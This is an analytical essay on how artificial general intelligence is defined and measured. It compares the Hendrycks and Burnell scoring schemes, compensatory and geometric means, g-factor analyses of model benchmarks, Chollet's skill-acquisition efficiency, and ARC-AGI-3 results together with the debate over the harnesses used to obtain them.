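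Burnell and colleagues would probably give more credit for the same notes. They favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They deliberately take no position on how a system stores its memories, and assess only how much it retains, for how long and how accurately. A model that keeps good notes could therefore score nothing for memory on one scheme and a respectable percentile on the other. Similarly, a patient with amnesia who keeps a diary may never miss an appointment, but a neurologist would still record the amnesia. Which score is more useful depends on whether one wants to diagnose the system's memory or predict how well it will perform.

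These scores are out of date, but nobody seems to have published a complete scoring of a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that the later GPT-5.4 would score higher in a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

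The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is piecemeal. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with a card-sorting task and name ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, as a related challenge. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve these puzzles, so it might well earn the adaptation point that GPT-5 missed.

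Astra could not improve on GPT-5's mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had the full 10%. The AGI Society lists a result of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but the scale stops at the human level and gives no credit for performance beyond it. A complete scoring of Astra would surely be higher than 57%, but how much higher depends mostly on memory, vision and speed, and the published results contain little information about those.

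### A list from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues drew their list from experiments in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science instead of from correlations between test scores. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks:

- perception, which includes reading and listening;
- generation, or producing text, speech, movements and computer actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory, which includes knowledge of the world;
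- reasoning;
- metacognition;
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several building blocks. Burnell and colleagues suppose that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how each faculty relates to performance at work.

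Burnell and colleagues' list gives less room to school subjects than the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list does. Mathematics and general knowledge together make up a fifth of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll score, whereas Burnell and colleagues put knowledge of every subject under memory. They also list learning and social cognition as separate faculties. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll score, understanding what other people believe is worth 2% and adaptation is worth 1%, though the tests of long-term storage also involve learning.

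The two lists also disagree about speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10% of the score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it but don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their approach seems better. A faster chip could raise a model's score on the Hendrycks scheme without any change to the model, even though the scheme is meant to measure the mind and not the equipment.

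Their protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible, vary in format, and include some that people find easy and machines find hard. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. In the third, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile. Each needs a margin of error, partly because an AI system can give very different answers to the same question.

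Burnell and colleagues say the human sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. This baseline is a compromise between two aims. They want to cover the full range of human ability, which is a reason to sample everyone. But they also want to know how systems would do in real situations, many of which require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and finish developing as adults.

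According to the paper, a system whose profile falls below the median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses, while a system above the median on all ten matches "at least 50% of the human sample".

A system exactly at the human median on each of the ten faculties equals or beats half of people on any one faculty, but a smaller share on all ten. Someone whose memory is worse than the system's may reason much better than it does, so the system hasn't matched that person. If the faculties were unrelated, the system would equal or beat about one person in a thousand on all ten (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but it could reach half only if the same people were below the median on every faculty.

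A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, however, loses to at most 1% of people on each. Even if these were different people for each faculty, they would total only 10%, so the system would match at least 90% of people on all ten. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system can match almost anyone in the sample, which is about right. They would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the whole range of human talent.

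No actual system seems to have a published profile yet. The three profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when it appeared in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to build the missing tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. zxsimon, a blogger who entered with a partner, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* how they submitted one test of metacognition and one of executive functions, the second of which won its category. Some parts of the protocol therefore now have candidate tests, but a profile also needs the human sample.

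### Why a body is not required

Gubrud's 1997 definition called for systems that could take over from people in industrial and military operations. None of the three later schemes requires a system to have a body. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills would make a system more general but should not be a condition of AGI. They note that most definitions concentrate on non-physical tasks, and that machines' physical abilities seemed to lag behind their other abilities. That lag makes the exclusion convenient but hardly justifies it, because a standard of matching people shouldn't leave out abilities just because machines do them poorly.

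Morris and colleagues allow that a system might need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world. In that case, the system would need a body to reach AGI, but the definition of AGI still would not require one.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". A surgeon who loses the use of both hands can no longer operate but is no less intelligent. The scheme still tests some of the thinking behind physical skill. One task is to say which path the zip on a pictured suitcase should follow, and another is to say where the stove is for someone standing at the refrigerator and facing the kitchen window. Tasks that involve pointing need only a virtual mouse.

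Burnell and colleagues draw the line less sharply. They include control of a body or robot under generation but leave out touch, smell and the sense of temperature for now, because nobody knows how much these matter for intelligent behaviour. They expect each extra sense to be somewhat useful, for instance to a system that helps with cooking.

If a definition of AGI leaves out physical abilities, a system could meet it and still be unable to cook. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also signed the Hendrycks paper, had earlier proposed working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen as one of five tests for AGI. The Hendrycks paper addresses this problem by using a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. That seems reasonable, provided nobody takes a score of 100% to mean that a system can replace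 workers in physical jobs such as cooking.

### One programmer, several verdicts

Ben Goertzel told *Scientific American* that "the human level is an arbitrary point" (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). "Human level" can also mean several different points. If five in every hundred adults can program, a system that programs better than two of those five is better than 97 of the hundred, because the other 95 can't program at all.

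| Who counts as "a human" | What the system must do | Verdict on programming |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult | Beat 50 adults in 100 | Passes easily, with 97 |
| The median skilled worker | Beat half of all programmers | Fails, with two in five |
| The best expert | Beat the best programmer alive | Fails |
| A composite of everyone | Match the best person at every task | Fails, and would need far more than programming to pass |

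The system is the same in every row. Morris and colleagues would use the second row and so would not rate the system Competent at this task. Burnell and colleagues would come closer to the first row, although their sample leaves out the least educated adults and they would count coding as only a small part of several faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the system no credit whichever row was used, because programming is not among their ten abilities. They aim to measure what well-educated people can often do, and leave specialised, economically valuable know-how to other measures.

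Todd argues that the standard should be skilled workers, because employers don't hire randomly chosen people for most jobs, so beating such people is not very interesting. This is persuasive if the question is whether a system could take over someone's work, but less so if the question is whether it has the breadth of a person, because no single person has the skills of all those workers. The median translator is usually a poor programmer, and the median programmer may know no accounting. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults in translation, programming and accounting would be "Competent" in each, but almost nobody alive has that combination of skills. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, so an ordinary adult might reach level 2 if the list consists of everyday tasks, but nobody could if it consists of professions.

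Hendrycks and colleagues reject what they call a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge, but their well-educated adult is also more accomplished than the phrase suggests. The standard moves from test to test:

- For speed, the system must equal the average well-educated adult.
- For full marks on the puzzles with grids of shapes, it must reach the 90th percentile of a human population.
- For science, it needs the top grade in two subjects of the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. About a fifth of candidates or fewer get that grade.
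- For mathematics, it must handle competition problems and some university calculus.

A clever graduate could do any one of these, but few could do all of them and also remember the faces, hear the rhythms and find the way out of the maze. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree. They give no total score for an actual group of adults, so nobody knows how many people would qualify as generally intelligent on this scale. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for lacking robust comparisons with people, and that criticism is justified here.

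The choice of people matters most for rare skills such as programming. For abilities that nearly everyone has, the median adult and the median skilled adult perform about equally well. Most people can match a name to a face after two days, so GPT-5's zero for long-term storage would count as a failure against any of these groups. Before Astra's release, Todd listed other things that AI systems did worse than almost all people, including managing a project for more than a couple of days (such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom) and learning from experience over more than about a week. A system with those weaknesses would fall short of even the median adult, no matter how well it could program.

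## Can many abilities be combined into one score?

GPT-5 scored 57% on the Hendrycks scale despite a zero for long-term memory storage, because its other scores made up for it. Compensability is the degree to which a scoring rule lets a high score in one ability offset a low score in another. A school average is fully compensatory, since a good mark in history can offset a bad one in chemistry. A driving test is much less compensatory, because a driver who runs a red light fails even if they park well.

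### Three ways to average

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the corresponding root, such as the square root for two scores. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. A system that scores 5 out of 10 on each of two abilities gets 5 on all three means. A system that scores 9 and 1 gets 5 on the arithmetic mean, 3 on the geometric and 1.8 on the harmonic. The geometric and harmonic means both penalise unevenness, the harmonic more severely.

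GPT-5's scores out of 10 were 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57, but their product is 0 because the memory score is 0. If that score were 1, the sum would be 58 and the product would be 7,257,600, whose tenth root is about 4.85.

| Rule | GPT-5's actual scores | With the zero raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |
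| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |

Raising the memory score from 0 to 1, a single point out of a hundred overall, moves the geometric mean across nearly half the scale, which is a bad property in a measure of progress. Above zero, the changes are more sensible. Raising memory from 1 to 2 would add about 3.5 percentage points, whereas raising general knowledge from 9 to 10 would add only half a point. The arithmetic mean would rise equally in both cases. If a system's worst ability is usually what stops it from finishing a job, the geometric mean weights these improvements more appropriately.

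The choice of mean does not affect which systems count as AGI on this scale. No ability can score more than 10, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten, whichever mean is used. The choice does matter for claims about partial progress and for anyone who would accept a lower pass mark. If the pass mark were 90%, a system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would pass under the arithmetic mean.

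### Averaging over the averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids picking one mean by using a whole range of them. The three means belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can compensate for low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height as the final score. The curve is flat if all ten scores are equal, and otherwise drops as p decreases and allows less compensation.

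GPT-5's curve starts at 58% at the lenient end (Fourati used an earlier version of the total). It falls to 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0, and is close to zero at p = −0.5 and below. The curve's average height is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is 0, but the result here is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. A smaller number would have given a lower result. True zeros would lower the final score only slightly, to about 22%. The range of p matters much more. Nearly all of GPT-5's 24% comes from values of p between 0 and 1, so a measure that covered only that half would give it about 45%. Fourati justifies the wider range as a balance between means that hide severe weaknesses and means that reduce every uneven system's score to nothing, which is reasonable, but other ranges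 would be reasonable too.

Fourati also argues that 24% matches independent evidence better than 58% does, because versions of GPT-5 solved only about 10% and 18% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. I would not put much weight on this match, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are not measured in the same unit. Harder puzzles would have lowered the share solved without affecting the share of human ability.

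### The case for letting strengths compensate

The argument for strict means is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and lasting learning needs long-term memory, so a serious weakness in one ability limits performance in others. The weakest component of a complex machine often limits the whole machine in the same way.

People often compensate for their weaknesses, though. A deaf adult would score close to zero on the hearing tests, so a strict mean would put that person's general intelligence close to zero. Few people would accept that result, because deaf people can use reading and sign language to do most of what others do by hearing. A rule that allows no compensation is therefore wrong to treat all ten listed abilities as indispensable.

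Strict means also depend on how finely the tester divides abilities. GPT-5's hearing score of 6 out of 10 is the sum of five parts, three of which were zero. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the parts of each ability, hearing fell from 60% to almost nothing and on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%. Fourati concludes that even the 24% is too generous. One could equally conclude that strict means are unreliable, because every system and every person will score zero on something if the tester divides abilities finely enough.

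Fourati accepts that no single number is enough and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the stricter measure. Another compromise is Morris and colleagues' rule that a system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A few failures do not lower a system's level under this rule, but many do, however well it performs on other tasks.

### Is there one ability behind the scores?

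An average would be easier to justify if all ten scores reflected a single underlying ability, as ten thermometers in a room reflect one temperature. Human test scores are a little like this, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single number for each person typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on a set of tests. Different sets of tests also yield nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95.

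This does not prove that one ability produces the scores. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, with any two tests sharing some of them. Abilities may also help one another grow. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In either case, *g* would summarise the scores without causing them.

Researchers have repeated the analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used leading models and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers safety tests, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks. Krakauer used five older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports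 results for ten common benchmarks.

| Study, newest first | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu (August 2026) | 96, counting settings of the same model separately | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026) | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |
| *AGC-Bench* (July 2026) | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |
| Krakauer (April 2026) | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
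| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (March 2026) | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a single factor explained 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models and twelve tests. Except on safety tests, one score summarises models' abilities better than people's.

Describing the safety test scores takes three factors. How strictly a model refuses requests is almost unrelated to the factor for truthfulness (correlation 0.01). These tests mostly measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do, so they are weak evidence against a single factor of ability. But they do show that whether one score is enough depends on which tests are included.

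The number of factors found also depends on the statistical rule for deciding how many to keep. Zhu's rule kept one. Ryan Burnell and three colleagues found three factors in 27 tasks in 2023, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 44 benchmarks in 2026.

Zhu therefore added a second kind of test, which measures how well a model's other results predict its score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For the work-related benchmarks, a simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small and disappeared with some prediction methods. A single number keeps most of the information in these benchmarks but probably not all of it.

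### Why a common factor may not be a common ability

If children aged five to fifteen take a spelling test and a long-jump test, the good spellers will tend to be good jumpers, because older children do better at both. The correlation comes from age, so most of it would disappear if all the children were ten.

Krakauer points out that developers build each language model to improve on earlier ones, train most models on overlapping internet text, and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Any of these practices could make scores on different tests rise together without a single ability behind them.

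Researchers can remove some of this effect by comparing each model's performance with that expected for its release date. When Krakauer did so, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, it fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks share, although the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no fall. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) controlled for model size (the number of adjustable values in a model) instead of release date, and the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that researchers had mistaken scale for a capability in earlier analyses.

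I think that conclusion goes too far. Older children really are better spellers, and a larger model may do better on everything because its size gives it more general ability. Zhu warns that release date is a proxy for real improvements in data and training. Adjusting for date or size shows that the common factor has a cause outside the tests, but not whether that cause works through one ability or through many that improve together.

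A better clue would be scores on different abilities diverging when developers train models differently, and there is some evidence of this. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and found a strong general factor that rises with model size. With that factor held constant, models trained to follow instructions scored better on instruction following and worse on a test of loosely structured reasoning. Krakauer found that the common factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

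A strong common factor also doesn't reveal abilities that every model lacks, because factor analysis uses only differences between models' scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both score zero on long-term memory storage. If every model did, factor analysis could still produce a nearly perfect general factor that doesn't reflect the gap.

### A one-number scale in use

Epoch AI publishes the best-known single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks to compare models from different years. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In the 1 September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, about 162. Its 90% uncertainty range, 159 to 166, overlapped with those of several rivals, so the index did not establish which model was best.

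The index is more useful for tracking trends. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points per year until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points per year afterwards. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the scale measures one ability or several that improve together.

It matters more for deciding whether a system is an AGI. The points are not percentages of human ability, and no score on the index marks the human level. Two models could also both score 160 even though one has a weakness that the other does not.

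### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale of intelligence is at most a convention. Like Legg and Hutter, they judge how general an intelligence is by the range of goals it can achieve and environments it can handle. There are a great many of both, so reducing them to one number requires sorting them into types, weighting each type, and choosing a rule for combining the results. A system that scores 3.56 under one set of choices will score quite differently under another that is about as plausible.

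Changing the range of p nearly doubled GPT-5's score on Fourati's measure. Scores on the universal measure likewise depend on the choice of reference machine.

The argument rules out a uniquely correct scale, but many comparisons don't depend on which scale is used. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on each of the ten Hendrycks abilities, so it scores at least as high under every weighting and every mean discussed here. Weights affect the ranking only when each system is better than the other at something. How often this is a problem depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. The correlations are strong among models on standard benchmarks, but presumably much weaker across a group that includes models, people and octopuses.

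Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call "strange intelligence", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways rarely seen in people. Human abilities are uneven too. Some people can name the weekday of any date across several centuries but struggle with ordinary tasks. An intelligence is strange only because it differs from the mixes of abilities that "we" are used to, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel want researchers to say who "we" are.

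They argue that odd errors do not disprove general ability. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. They also argue that high scores on one kind of test are not enough to prove general ability. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests. In people, such scores may go along with wider abilities, but testers cannot assume that the same is true of machines.

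Both points apply to single tasks or small groups of tasks. A system that cannot retain anything new from one week to the next has a broader weakness, which would affect most long projects. Its failures would be evidence against general ability, unlike the strawberry error.

### Are people general?

All the measures based on human ability rest on the assumption that people have general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption. They argue that evolution fitted people for a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computer programs play far better than he does, so in their view he is good at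 chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. It is circular to define generality by what people can do and then use people as the example of it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

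They are right about real brains, but the Carlsen example is about depth in one skill. It shows that the best human chess player is far from the best possible one, not how many different things a person can do. Carlsen can also cook a meal, follow a conversation and learn a new card game, and a chess program can do none of these.

Goldfeder and colleagues' stronger argument is that the range of human abilities is tiny compared with everything computable. This would matter if "general" meant "able to do everything". They read the word in roughly that way, so they see a contradiction in Chollet's remark that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". But few words like "general" are absolute. A person can be tall even though buildings are taller. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat generality as a matter of degree, so that every intelligence is narrow in some respects and general to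 some extent. On that reading, people are far more general than a chess program and far less general than Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, and a criterion for AGI has to say how much generality is enough.

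## Is skill at known tasks enough, or must a test measure learning something new?

Most of the scores discussed so far measure what a system can already do, which François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on enough examples. The score then reveals little about how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

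Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things too. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because IBM's engineers worked out how to play and wrote that into the program. Chollet uses this to answer the common complaint that whenever a machine masters a task, critics decide the task never required thinking. He thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence was in the people who made the program. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

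Chollet accepts skill tests for some purposes. A post office that wants software to read handwritten postcodes only needs to know how well the software reads them. But people expect an AGI to handle work its makers did not foresee, and a list of mastered tasks is weak evidence that it can.

### Dividing by the head start

Suppose three people get the same mark in a test of spoken Portuguese. One is a Spanish speaker who studied for two months, one an English speaker who studied for four years, and one an English speaker who studied for two months. Their skill is equal, but the last of them is clearly the best learner. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little a system needs in order to become good at something new, and his formula has a term for each thing that separates these three people:

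- **Priors** are whatever the system starts with that helps with the task, such as the Spanish speaker's vocabulary.
- **Experience** is the useful new information the system receives while learning. Four years of lessons contain more of it than two months.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the test goes beyond the training. It is low if the examiner only uses sentences from the textbook, and high if the examiner starts an unscripted conversation.

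The core of the formula is a fraction, averaged over many tasks:

intelligence = average of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

If two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the required skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, the one that needs 0.2 units of experience scores 2, and the one that needs 0.8 scores about 0.67. The full formula also weights each task by its value and the skill level required, and accounts for the different courses of training that could bring a system to that level. It averages over a stated scope of tasks, so a system's intelligence is relative to that scope.

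Chollet measures all three terms by the lengths of computer programs. Priors, for example, are the share of the shortest solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Like Legg and Hutter, he uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate exactly.

The formula also counts knowledge against a learner, so a well-read person who solves a new problem scores lower than an ignorant one who solves it equally well. This suits a measure of learning but not a measure of problem solving, since anyone with a problem would rather consult the well-read person. Morris and colleagues avoid choosing between learning and problem solving by requiring both.

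### Two tests made of coloured grids

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), is designed to hold the head start roughly constant by using only knowledge that nearly everyone has, and to keep experience small by giving a handful of examples. It does not calculate the formula itself.

Each example is a pair of coloured grids, before and after some change. In one published task, the first grid in each pair has green outlines on a black background. In the second grid, black cells completely enclosed by an outline have turned yellow, and everything else is the same. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must produce the second. This takes some idea of an object and of inside and outside, but no schooling. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

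The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, says people need about 30 seconds for such a task. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made further progress.

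ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each task, which took people about 300 seconds. The winning competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. Commercial models had reached such scores earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026.

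Some of this skill may come from extensive training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, and cites one model's reasoning as evidence. ARC tasks reach a model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's instructions neither named the test nor explained which number stood for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the correct ARC code.

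A model trained this way no longer has to learn much from the examples in each puzzle, so Chollet's objection to chess also applies to his own puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or what counts as winning.

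In the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, notice the small picture in the top left corner, and guess that the aim is to reproduce it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both effects by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero.

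The games test four components of what the foundation calls agentic intelligence:

- exploration, since the player gets information only by acting;
- modelling, or turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next;
- goal-setting, because the player must work out what to aim for;
- planning and execution, including changing course when something unexpected happens.

Levels get harder and build on earlier ones, which exposes lucky wins. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter until the second level, which required the real rule, and the model never found it.

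To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They kept objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They also tried to make the games unlike existing ones and unlike each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

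### What "human level" means here

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any particular skill. Ten people tried each game, for the first time and without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The slogan "Humans score 100%", from ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), means that some people out of ten finished every game in the set, not that an ordinary person gets full marks. Many participants gave up, and someone who gives up on the fourth level of a game gets nothing for the rest of it.

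The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level, the foundation set the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of people was even. To score a system on that level, it divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Taking fewer actions than the baseline earns a small, capped bonus, and later levels count for more.

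Squaring means that trial and error earns almost no credit. In a 2025 pilot competition, the two best entries searched for a win by trying as many actions as possible, and the better one scored 12.58%. The official test also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model may think for an hour between moves, or simulate the next hundred, without penalty. The designers chose the number of actions as a single proxy for data, time, computing and risk. This captures Chollet's "experience" quite well, but it leaves out the effort of thinking.

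### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Two harnesses have since produced very different scores. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer supplies.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
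|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two entries marked "probably" come from ARC Prize's results table, which does not list the harness. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those models' adapter scores, so the other two figures are probably adapter scores too.

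A model can do well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, again with no harness stated. ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems to measure something ARC-AGI-2 does not, though part of the gap could come from how the model handles its notes.

### Was it the model or the harness?

Under the standard harness, a model can reason privately before each move, but on the next turn it can still see its visible reply and not that reasoning. The provider adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long, which developers call compaction. The adapter doesn't tell the model how to play.

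ARC Prize published Astra's results for six settings of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It did better there with reasoning off (35.2%) than on the "low" setting (17.5%), possibly because a model with no private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

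TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly argues that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares two different tests, and that the fair comparison is 7.8% to 62.7%. There is also good reason to be suspicious of harnesses in general, because a designer can put the solution into one. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The skill they had built in raised the score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but it didn't transfer to another, where the score stayed at 0%.

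Competition entries raise the same worry. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices. The engineering is impressive, but with so many choices involved, it is hard to say how much of the intelligence is the agent's.

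In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported an even higher score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had unchanged Claude models write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan. But they used the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study beforehand. They also used a second model to rerun the games that went badly, and kept the better result.

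The provider adapter, by contrast, consists of general features that any customer can switch on, and nobody designed it around these games. It also brings the test closer to what the human players did. They had no notepad or code interpreter, but they remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had to continue from a note would do badly at most games, and nobody would take the result as a measure of that person's intelligence.

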